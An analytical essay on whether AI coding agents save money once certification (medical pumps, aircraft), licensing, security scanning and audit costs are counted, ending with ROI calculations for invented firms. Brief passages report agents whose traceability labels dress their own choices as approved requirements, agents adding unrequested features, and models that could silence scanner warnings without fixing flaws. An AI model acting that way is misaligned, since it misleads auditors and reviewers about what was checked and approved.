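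A medical device manufacturer has to write down what the software must do, analyse how it could harm a patient, and design measures against each hazard. It then has to show which test covers which requirement, usually in a table called a trace matrix. BioT, which sells software to device makers, stresses in *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices* that all of these documents are still required when AI writes the code.

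To sell the pump in the United States, the manufacturer also submits documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's 2023 guidance has two levels of documentation, according to *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), by the consultancy Innolitics. The higher level, for software that could kill or seriously injure someone, adds a detailed design and tests of individual parts.

Who wrote the code matters less for medical devices than under the card standard, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole device either way. The harder problem is code that no person has read, which Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* calls "dark code". Innolitics reports that many regulatory consultants think a vibe-coded program could never win clearance. It disagrees, but it is paid to help firms through the process. Neither the standard nor the guidance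 bans AI-written code, so Innolitics is probably right that clearance is possible, though the firm may not have saved any time.

Requirements that AI derives from code match the code, including its mistakes. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists deriving requirements from code among the useful applications of AI, and doing so can help people understand old code. But if an agent writes the code first and lets the pump accept 1,200 millilitres an hour when the safe limit is 999, the derived requirement will permit 1,200 and the test will confirm that the pump accepts it. Somebody has to work out the safe limit from what the drug does to patients, and writing code faster doesn't speed that up.

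It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to validate the AI tool. The FDA's final guidance of September 2025 recommends checks in proportion to risk on software that firms use in production and quality control. It excludes software that is part of a device, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The guidance would probably cover an AI tool that decides whether a finished pump has passed its test, but it is less clear whether it covers one that drafts the pump's code. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the FDA left some of the industry's concerns about validating tools unanswered. A second edition of IEC 62304 may change the requirements. In May 2026, Chen advised firms in *IEC 62304 Edition 2* to prepare for new levels of process rigour and provisions on AI.

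### Aircraft

Aviation authorities mainly use DO-178C, a 2011 standard, to approve software for civil aircraft, according to LDRA's *DO-330*. LDRA sells testing tools, but the European regulator EASA also recognises the standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to how its failure would affect the aircraft. Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Level D, where a failure would be a minor problem, has 26.

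At the higher levels, the firm has to trace each requirement for the aircraft down to detailed software requirements, then to the code and the tests. It also has to trace the code back to the requirements, so if an agent adds a feature that nobody requested, the firm has to remove that code or write and justify a requirement for it. The tests must come from the requirements too. An agent that writes tests by reading its own code can easily test what the code does instead of what the requirements specify.

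The developer who instructs an agent is best treated as the author here as well, so somebody else has to verify the code. A second copy of the same model would be a doubtful substitute, since it may share the first copy's blind spots. Independent checks can involve tools, but relying on a tool's verdict raises the problem of tool qualification, which means proving that the tool itself can be trusted for a particular job. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do this. The firm's duty depends on how it uses the tool:

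| Use of an AI tool | Must the firm qualify the tool? |
|---|---|
| Drafts code that then goes through every normal check | No |
| Writes code, and the firm skips some checks because it trusts the tool | Yes, to the strictest level for Level A software |
| Checks test results, and nobody reviews its verdicts | Yes, but less strictly |

The strictest qualification takes nearly as much testing as Level A software itself, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

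Conventional code generators can be qualified. For example, engineers draw a model of the software in Ansys's SCADE tools, which turn it into code. Ansys's *Your Guide to Implementing DO-178C Standard* reports that the tools are qualified to the highest levels, so a firm can drop some of its checks on the generated code. A language model is much harder to qualify. In *DO-178C Traceability*, a blog post from a software project, leocamello notes that the same prompt can produce different code each time. Making the output repeatable wouldn't be enough, because the model could still repeat a wrong answer. The ELISA slides conclude that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

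So the older generators can remove whole steps of verification, while a language model that writes much more flexibly mostly speeds up the writing.

### The same ten lines in a shop and a pump

Here is a small function that accepts a number only if it lies within a permitted range:

```python
def accept(value, low, high):
    try:
        number = float(value)
    except ValueError:
        log("not a number")
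        return None
    if low <= number <= high:
        return number
    log("out of range")
    return None
```

The shop uses the ten lines to check a parcel's weight, and the pump uses them to check the rate a nurse enters. (A real pump would probably use a language such as C, but the logic would be the same.) After rejecting a number, the shop's page asks the customer to try again, while the pump might keep the old rate, stop, or sound an alarm. Stopping could be as dangerous as an overdose for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. The ten lines don't determine what the pump does after rejecting a number, so the manufacturer has to decide, justify the decision and test it on the pump.

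The hours might look like this, using invented figures:

| Step | Web shop | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and hazard analysis | 0 | 8 |
| Writing the code by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Review by a second person | 0.25 | 3 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 19 |
| Approval, trace matrix and other records | 0.25 | 9 |
| **Total** | **2** | **40** |

An agent that writes the function in 15 minutes saves 45 minutes in both cases, which is 38% of the shop's total time but only 2% of the pump maker's. Most of the pump maker's other 39 hours don't offset this saving, because the company would have spent them on hand-written code too. Certification mainly makes the saving a small share of the total time.

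However, the gain is small enough that if the pump's engineers need one extra hour to work out why the agent handled errors as it did, the change takes longer than it would have by hand. An extra hour would also erase the shop's gain, but the shop is less likely to need it because nobody will ask it to justify every line.

Agents could save the pump maker much more if they helped with the other 39 hours. Researchers are already trying this in aviation, where *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that draft requirements to replace slow manual work. The drafts still need checking, since *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on safety-critical engineering, warns that language models' output remains prone to errors and may not meet quality requirements.

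### What is known about the cost

Claims about audit savings tend to come from vendors. In *Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments*, Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, tells payment card security assessors that AI can cut manual effort by automating reviews and work papers. This claim is about auditors using AI, so it isn't evidence on whether AI-written code takes more or less time to audit. Estimating how much audit work offsets the productivity gains would require comparing the hours that similar firms spend on audit evidence for AI-written and hand-written changes.

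The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k), the usual application for a device such as an infusion pump, was about $26,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, not counting the manufacturer's own work. The fee is the same whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code, so AI adds to this cost only if it leads a firm to submit more applications. Minor software changes generally don't need a new one. In aviation the main cost is labour, and *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) describes certification as heavily dependent on manual effort, though it covers engines, not software.

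### Copied code and the Copilot lawsuit

A firm may also have to show that it has the right to use its code. Open-source licences let anyone reuse a program on certain conditions. Many require only that copies of the program include the licence and the author's name. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, also requires anyone who distributes a program that incorporates GPL code to offer that program's source code on the same terms.

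An agent can break these conditions without anybody noticing. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 sometimes reproduced code from public projects from memory, and a model that does this may leave out the licence. If the copied code is under the GPL and runs only on the shop's server, the shop usually doesn't have to publish anything, because it isn't distributing the program. The pump maker ships its code inside every pump, so it would have to offer the source code or replace the copied part, which would mean repeating some of those 19 hours of testing.

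Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over such copying in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the author's name or licence. By 2026, three claims remained. One was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans removing or altering copyright information, and the other two were for breach of contract.

On September 16, 2026, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the first claim. Judge Miller reasoned in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. The court accepted, however, that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case.

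CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) goes too far in claiming, in its full title, that the ruling "saves AI training". CCIA is a technology industry group that had filed a brief supporting GitHub. The court declined to consider the programmers' separate argument about the code that went into Copilot because they had raised it improperly, and the complaint did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. CCIA itself concedes that AI-written code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be evidence that somebody removed a notice.

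The appeal did not cover the contract claims, which allege that the companies broke open-source licences. The trial court had earlier refused to dismiss those claims, according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. All of these claims are against the companies behind the tool, so a win for GitHub wouldn't protect the pump maker if a programmer found his own code in its pumps.

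### Whether anybody owns AI-written code

Under US copyright law, only a human can be an author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made by itself. Most software mixes human-written and AI-written code, and the Copyright Office lets people claim the parts they wrote and their selection and arrangement of the rest. Applicants for registration must identify any substantial parts that AI generated.

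LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux came from AI, its licence will become unenforceable in the US and companies will be able to close off the code. This seems exaggerated, because a company that copied all of Linux would also be copying decades of human work. The argument is stronger for a new program that an agent wrote almost entirely by itself.

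Weak copyright does the shop very little harm, because its code stays on its own server where competitors can't see it. A firm that sells software has more to lose, so it may want to record what its developers wrote or rearranged themselves, which adds another small task to each change.

### Rules that make a person answer for the code

The Linux kernel has some of the clearest rules on AI contributions. Contributors sign off on each change to certify that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from signing off and requires the human who submits the change to review all the AI-written code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. The policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

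The original policy also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with a tag, and the September 2026 version still did. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. By early November, the rules no longer included it. Contributors are still expected to disclose their tools when they submit a change, but without a tag in the permanent record, researchers will find it harder to trace later flaws to AI.

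Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects any ban on AI tools and wants developers to understand their code, whatever tools they use to write it. In November 2026, Libreboot, a project that makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban on AI-written code with a policy of reducing it, with exceptions where necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

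The kernel's rules also move some of the checking from maintainers to contributors. Anyone who uses AI to find a significant bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it before reporting it, because maintainers were losing too much time to unverified reports. Under the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, maintainers can ask for extra testing or put AI-written changes at the back of the queue. They can also reject a change without a detailed review if the contributor can't explain and defend it.

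## How far automation can reduce these costs

The critics' fifth premise is that automation cannot remove the added costs. The best reply is that the tools that write the code can also check and repair it, often for a few cents. In the ETH Zurich experiments, agents recognised flaws in their own code about 70% of the time when asked. Several automatic methods reduce the number of flaws, so the premise is wrong if taken literally. But automation has so far done much less to reduce the human work of deciding which findings matter.

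### Asking for secure code

The easiest method is to ask for secure code in the prompt. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this with descriptions of 100 small web applications. Claude Code and Codex each built every application twice, once from a prompt that described only the features and once from a prompt that added a paragraph of security requirements, such as using safe database commands and protecting stored passwords. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

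| Scanner findings | Features only | With the security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High severity, in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High severity, in packages it uses | 198 | 344 |

The security paragraph cut findings by about a third with both tools, and nearly halved the serious ones in the code the agents wrote. But total serious findings rose by 32%, because the agents used about six packages per application instead of three. Some of the added packages were unnecessary. Of the 46 Node.js applications, 20 had no users or accounts, but the agents gave 95% of these a login or session package with the security paragraph, compared with 45% without it. They apparently took "hash passwords" as a request for a password system.

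Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings that came only from newly added packages. The 12 applications that met the same requirements with other packages had no serious package warnings, so prompts that name the packages to use might solve most of this problem. However, 12 is a small sample, and Andročec noticed the pattern after the experiment.

Fewer findings do not necessarily mean fewer exploitable flaws. Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit any of the findings, and most of the reduction came from issues such as missing security headers and cookie settings. If the shop's order page has nine poor settings and one SQL injection flaw, a prompt that corrects only the settings removes 90% of the findings, but an attacker can still download every order.

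Andročec also set aside 11% of the scanners' original findings as probable false alarms, and somebody would have to sort through the rest. The extra computing was modest, with the median build time rising from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex. Nearly all the applications started, but the experiment didn't test whether their features worked.

Andročec expects the method to help most when an agent builds something new and chooses its default settings. That would fit the results on SusVibes, where agents worked on existing projects and security hints helped very little.

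### Giving the agent specific requirements

A fixed paragraph can't say how many confirmation codes a visitor to the order page may try. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested a more specific method, in which software picks requirements from a security manual to suit each task and an assumed level of risk. A model then wrote the 28 BaxBench applications with and without them, and a third time with a list of the flaws the tests would look for:

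| What the model received | Programs that worked | Worked and survived attacks | Survivors among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| A list of the tested flaws | 27 | 23 | 85% |

Working programs became about as secure as when the model knew what the tests would check. But only one more program passed every test, because five fewer worked. In four of the six tasks where the requirements made the program fail, the code was stricter than the test allowed. One program rejected the password `pass1` for being too short, and another refused a request containing an unknown field. A firm might welcome the stricter password rule, but refusing unknown fields could break a connection to an older system that has always sent them. The other two programs had ordinary bugs.

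There were so few programs that the security improvement could be due to chance. When a coding agent wrote the programs instead, the number that passed every check fell slightly in both frameworks tested. The same person wrote the study and the manual, but not the benchmark.

The main run cost about $33 for 84 programs, or 39 cents each. People have to write the manual, keep it current and classify each application's risk. Gaps in the manual carry over into the code. The software supplied 41 requirements for one program, but none covered text patterns that take a very long time to process, and an attack using such a pattern succeeded.

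Dividing the work among several agents may prevent some of the broken functions. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to plan the program, another to identify security risks, a third to write the code and a fourth to review it. With GPT-4o, an old model, the share of short tasks with working, secure code rose from 50% to 71%, while the share with working code, secure or not, barely changed. Each task cost about four cents and took about 28 seconds. On BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5's share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 42% to 61%, but almost a quarter of its working programs were still vulnerable.

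### Training models to plan for security

Developers forget to ask for secure code, so a model that considers security unprompted would be more useful. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks where both wrote working code. Qwen's code was less secure, and Qwen was less than half as likely as Sol to plan and test effectively for risks that the task didn't mention.

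Researchers trained Qwen on 1,648 examples. Most showed how to write code, while others showed how to list the risks beforehand or write security tests. One version then practised on tasks with automatic tests, receiving a reward of 1 for code that passed both the functional and security tests and 0.5 for code that passed only the functional tests. Another version learned to imitate the answers it gave when it had a hint about the security flaw.

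On new web applications, the version trained with rewards raised the share of working code from 34% to 51%, and the share that was also secure from 18% to 34%. Among working programs, the secure share rose from about 55% to 67%. The gains were much smaller for new features in real projects, where the secure share rose from 13.3% to 15.3% at best, little more than the variation between runs. But on SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw absent from the training, the version trained with hints improved from 7.7% to 19.2%.

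Security training didn't make Qwen worse at ordinary programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in real projects, rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, depending on the version. Some of this gain may have come from imitating GPT-5.6 Sol and another stronger model, which supplied the training examples. Developers of the best models have no stronger model to copy, so they may gain less.

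Wang and colleagues used eight high-end Nvidia chips for the training. A model's developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, though the extra planning and testing take some computing on each task. Firms wouldn't have to change how they work, but they would still have to check the code. The tests don't show how often the trained model adds unnecessary protection, which somebody has to maintain.

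### Scanning and repairing finished code

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested automatic repair on 26 short Python tasks that invite security flaws. A Claude model wrote each program, then two static analysers and a second copy of the model looked for problems. The first copy rewrote the program using their findings, and the analysers checked it again. Across four Claude models, warnings fell by 57% on average, or by 42% when the first copy saw only the second copy's findings.

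Even with all the findings, between 25% and 35% of the programs still had a warning after repair, depending on the model. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of warning, so a firm would have to scan every repair. The process takes at least three model calls instead of one, which costs little compared with a developer's time.

The 57% probably overstates the improvement, because Surikov used the same analysers to guide the model's repairs and to measure the result. A model could rewrite the code in a way that removes the warning but not the security flaw. Surikov also didn't test whether the repaired programs worked, so a repair that deleted the order lookup would count as a success.

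The AI laboratories have tried scanning on a far larger scale. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reported the first results in *Project Glasswing* (2026). By May 2026, the model had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, which is a very good rate for a scanner, and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had claimed.

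Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and only 75 had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

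Companies seem to fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. They don't have to coordinate with volunteers, so open source may be a poor guide to repair times inside a firm. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But Anthropic sells the tool, and the figure doesn't show how many hours customers spent or whether any patches broke something.

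Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service sends unreviewed findings directly to projects that opt in. This removes a delay but shifts the sorting from Anthropic to the maintainers.

### Why better scanners can mean more work

The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with perhaps 30 billion installations, have described this work in unusual detail. In September 2025, their security team of seven handled three or four reports a week (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said they were getting more than one a day (post quoted in Willison 2026). About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to his *Daniel's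 week* of October 24, 2026.

At first, many of the AI-written reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to discourage these. By October, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), the made-up reports were "practically gone", even though every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Many reports now include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce.

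Better reports take longer to handle. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that a maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but needs hours or days to assess a real bug that might be a vulnerability. The fix itself is usually quick. Valsorda (2026), who led security for the programming language Go for years, similarly argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to deciding which ones are real.

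In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The results appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| The maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. Some of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed.

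About 91% of these findings were real problems, nearly the same share as in Anthropic's May figures, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Part of the difference is that the May figures covered findings the model rated as serious, while it rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. curl's maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they count as a vulnerability. A scanner can identify bugs very accurately and still leave people most of the work of judging how serious each one is. Similarly, a week's work on curl in June by OpenAI's partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits produced 22 issues, of which the maintainers treated one as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, June 12, 2026).

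Stenberg's October slides quote an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A sensible firm would probably start with the 1,000 findings rated as high severity, but reviewing those would still cost about $36,000, more than 100 times as much as the scan.

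Most of this extra work should be temporary if the scanner is finding old flaws. Suppose the shop's code contains 120 undiscovered flaws, and its developers add four a month and fix four a month. A new scanner then finds 30 a month, and the shop fixes them all. For almost five months, the shop does more than seven times as much repair work as before. Once the old flaws are gone, repairs fall back to four a month, and attackers have far fewer flaws to find.

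A better model that finds subtler flaws would start the process again, which may be what curl is experiencing. Stenberg thinks the wave will probably slow eventually, but in October he expected no relief for several months. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the maintainers now handle minor vulnerability reports in public so that more people can help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time because of a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what they were submitting.

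The flood of reports isn't good evidence about the cost of AI-written code. curl is almost 30 years old, and people wrote much of it before coding agents existed. The maintainers' extra work comes from AI's ability to find flaws, and a firm would face the same work even if it banned AI from writing code, so most of it shouldn't count against the productivity gains. Fixing the flaws also makes users safer. Version 8.23.0 of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in October, including one of the very few since 2021 that Stenberg and his colleagues have rated high severity.

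### Who signs the evidence

AI can also prepare some of the evidence that auditors ask for. In the BaxBench experiment, the model labelled parts of its code with the requirements they were meant to satisfy. It did this in 27 of the 28 programs written with the manual's requirements, producing 468 labels. Only four labels named a requirement that the model hadn't been given. For 15 requirements that were easy to check with a text search, the file contained the right kind of protection in 95% of cases. The labels resemble the trace matrix that a medical device maker has to produce, and they add almost no cost.

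But a text search can't show that the protection works, and a label can make an agent's own decision look like an official requirement. In a companion test, the model wrote a Fibonacci function and chose to reject inputs above 100,000. It labelled this limit with a requirement about handling errors safely, whose title mentions no limit. An auditor could easily assume that somebody had approved the number. Checking the labels with a second model may not be enough, because the language model that judged security in that test twice gave such a label as its reason for passing the code.

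A person therefore still has to approve the evidence. The manual requires a security engineer to approve the risk classification of any application above the lowest level. The Cyber Resilience Act and the payment card standard also leave final responsibility with the firm and its staff.

Signing an approval takes a minute, but a person may need hours to learn enough to sign it honestly. In the earlier example, the pump maker spent nine hours on approval and records for ten lines of code. If AI cut the drafting of that paperwork to one hour and an engineer needed three more to check it, the firm would save five hours, far more than the 45 minutes it saved by having an agent write the function. The firm would save no time if the checking took eight hours.

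## Putting gains and costs in one account

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) estimates the gains and costs of AI coding tools in dollars for an imaginary organisation. Readers can replace the sample figures with their own in an online calculator. DORA wrote the report with Google Cloud's consultants, who sell help with such projects, but it describes the result as "a high-uncertainty estimate meant to spark a conversation".

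### A sample calculation for 500 staff

The organisation has 500 technical staff, including product managers and designers as well as developers. Each costs $176,000 a year with taxes and overheads, so the payroll is $88 million. The first year with AI looks like this:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 12.5% of $88 million | +$11,000,000 |
| Revenue from extra features | 6 features × 33% that succeed × $500,000 | +$990,000 |
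| Extra downtime | $1,344,000 − $1,000,000 | −$344,000 |
| Tools and training | 500 × $9,930, plus $100,000 for infrastructure | −$5,065,000 |
| Temporary dip in productivity | 15% of $88 million, for 3 months | −$3,300,000 |
| **First-year surplus** | | **+$3,281,000** |

The last two costs are the firm's investment, $8,365,000 in total, and the surplus is a 39% return on it.

The 12.5% is about one hour of an eight-hour day, after subtracting the time people spend checking the AI's work. The firm keeps its staff and avoids hiring more people to do the extra work, so its payroll doesn't fall by $11 million.

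The $344,000 downtime figure assumes that releases rise from 50 to 56 a year and that the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. It also assumes that each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour. The extra releases alone account for $120,000 of the total, and the higher failure rate accounts for the rest. In the tools and training row, training costs $9,600 per person, and AI licences and usage cost $330.

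All of these inputs are assumptions. For example, DORA's 2025 survey linked AI use to less stable releases, but it didn't find a rise from 5% to 6%.

The costs in the table offset about 73% of the gains. Training and the dip account for most of that. Downtime, the only cost that depends directly on flaws in the code, offsets about 3%.

### What is missing and what may count twice

The calculation has no input for breaches, audits or legal duties. Downtime covers only failures that interrupt the service, and the SQL injection flaw on the shop's order page could leak orders for months without causing any downtime. DORA suggests including damage to the firm's reputation in the hourly cost of downtime, but the harm from a leak doesn't depend on how long the site is offline. The calculation also omits the work of recording approvals for an auditor or updating a product's risk assessment, because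 that work causes no downtime.

Some of the omitted items are gains. Developers who enjoy their work more may stay longer, and DORA estimates that replacing one costs 1.5 to 2 times a year's salary. It leaves out this saving because the link to AI varies so much.

The sample may also count saved time twice, once as avoided hiring and again as revenue from extra features, because developers may have used the saved hours to build those features. DORA acknowledges the overlap but allows it on the grounds that reality is not so clear-cut. Without the extra revenue, the surplus falls to $2.3 million and the return to 27%. The sample also treats revenue as profit, which would be a serious mistake for a retailer that has to buy the goods it sells.

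The treatment of the dip matters more. The sample counts the 12.5% saving for all 12 months, including the three in which it assumes productivity falls by 15%, so the firm gets only 2.5% less done than usual during the dip. But DORA's chart shows the dip as a fall below the level before AI. If the firm gets 15% less done than it did before AI, it saves no time in those months, and $2.75 million of the gain disappears. The surplus is then $531,000, a return of 6%. Leaving out the extra revenue as well turns the surplus into a loss of $459,000.

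A firm could also overstate its costs by counting some hours of checking three times. It is supposed to subtract checking from the time saved, DORA also names checking as one cause of the dip, and the firm might then add review as a separate cost.

### How much extra work the surplus can pay for

Because the sample leaves out most security and compliance work, its surplus shows how much of that work the firm could afford. Divided among 500 people, $3,281,000 is about $6,560 each. An hour of work costs about $85 ($176,000 divided by 2,080 hours), so the surplus pays for some 78 hours per person a year, or 1.5 hours a week. In general:

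> **Affordable extra work, as a share of working time** = time saved − (other costs − other gains) ÷ payroll

In the sample, the other costs (tools, training, the dip and downtime) total $8,709,000, and the only other gain is the $990,000 of revenue. That leaves 12.5% − 8.8% = 3.7%, or 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week. If staff spend more than 1.5 hours a week on security and compliance work beyond the checking already subtracted, the firm loses money in the first year.

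The 1.5 hours is an average over all 500 people. If only 200 of them did the extra work, each could spend 3.7 hours a week on it.

The margin varies a lot with the accounting choices:

| Version of the sample | Surplus | Affordable extra work per person |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $3.3 million | 1.5 hours a week |
| Without the extra revenue | $2.3 million | 1.0 hour |
| Without time saved during the dip | $0.5 million | 0.2 hours |
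| A later year with no dip | $6.6 million | 3.0 hours |
| A later year with no dip and no training | $11.4 million | 5.2 hours |

For a firm this size, preventing breaches may cost more than the added risk of having one. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. If AI-written code raised the firm's annual chance of such a breach by five percentage points, its expected loss would rise by about $250,000 a year, equivalent to seven minutes of work per person a week.

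### Changing the assumptions

The time saved has the largest effect on the gain. With everything else in the sample unchanged, the first year looks like this:

| Working time saved | First-year result | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −$4.2 million | −50% |
| 8.8% | about zero | 0% |
| 12.5% | +$3.3 million | 39% |
| 18% | +$8.1 million | 97% |

At 4%, the firm would still lose $0.9 million in a later year without the dip, provided it kept paying for training.

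The 4% and 18% are also the time savings that METR estimated for two groups of developers in late 2025, but those estimates can't go directly into the calculation. They are very uncertain, and they cover particular coding tasks, while the calculation requires the share of the whole working week that everybody saves, including the product managers. If such tasks fill half the week, saving 18% of the time on them saves 9% of the week, barely enough to break even.

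Time per task can also hide differences in the work. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. A developer who saves an hour by skipping tests appears more productive, but the firm may have to spend that hour later. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of work done with agents, criticizes productivity studies for leaving out the cost of the tools and the long-term maintenance of the code.

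The length of the dip can also determine whether the return is positive. Each month costs $1.1 million, so the surplus disappears if the dip lasts about six months instead of three. Faros' *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator* reran the sample with a 12-month dip and got a return of −36.2%. Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, chose 12 months because incidents and bugs kept rising over two years in its records of 22,000 developers. But tasks completed per developer rose by 33.7% in the same records, which is hard to reconcile with a year of productivity 15% below normal. The cost of falling quality is real, but it should be counted under failed releases and repairs.

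Faros also tested a failure rate of 15% with the original three-month dip, and the return fell to 15.1%. It found no statistically significant change in the failure rate itself, so it based the 15% on incidents per pull request, which had more than tripled. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. If downtime costs grew by that much, the return would still be 36%. Combining the longer dip and the higher failure rate with fewer releases and many more new features gave a return of −18.9%. The longer dip causes that loss and is the least convincing of these changes.

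The $330 a year for AI licences and usage looks far too low for a firm that uses agents heavily. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs businesses an average of $150–250 per developer per month, or $1,800–3,000 a year. If the firm paid the upper figure for all 500 people, the surplus would fall from $3.3 million to $1.9 million. The surplus would reach zero at about $570 per person per month.

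Some firms already spend more than that. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a developer at a games studio says his company considers $200 a month too expensive, while people he talks to at startups treat $1,000 as normal. At $1,000 a month for everyone, the sample firm would lose $2.6 million in its first year, before counting the cost of any extra security work.

### Three invented firms

Companies with different products would have different costs even if their developers used the same tools. The three compared here are a firm that builds prototypes for its own staff to try, the online shop after it has grown into a larger retailer, and the maker of the infusion pump. Each has 25 technical staff at $176,000 per person, so its payroll is $4.4 million and 1% of working time costs $44,000. The time saved is now a gross figure, checking is counted as a separate cost, and there is no dip.

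Every input in this table is an assumption:

| Assumed input | Prototypes | Retailer | Pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time saved | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Tools and training per person | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Added checking and repair, share of working time | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Added legal and audit work, share of working time | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Added chance of a serious incident per year | 0 points | 3 points | 0.1 points |
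| Cost of that incident to the firm | – | $5 million | $7 million |

The pump maker saves little time because writing code is a small part of its work. The retailer's incident is a data breach that costs roughly the average IBM reports. The pump maker's incident is a recall, with its cost taken from *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026). That estimate is probably too high because it divides the cost of quality problems across the global medical device industry by the number of recalls in the United States alone.

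These inputs give the following results:

| Per year | Prototypes | Retailer | Pump maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $1,100,000 | $660,000 | $176,000 |
| Tools and training | −$125,000 | −$125,000 | −$125,000 |
| Checking and repair | −$44,000 | −$220,000 | −$44,000 |
| Legal and audit work | $0 | −$44,000 | −$44,000 |
| Expected incidents | $0 | −$150,000 | −$7,000 |
| **Net gain** | **+$931,000** | **+$121,000** | **−$44,000** |
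| **Offset** | **15%** | **82%** | **125%** |

For the prototype firm, the result depends mostly on whether the extra prototypes are worth building. The firm comes out ahead if more than about 15% of the saved time produces something useful, and loses money otherwise. Security hardly matters as long as the prototypes stay internal and use made-up data.

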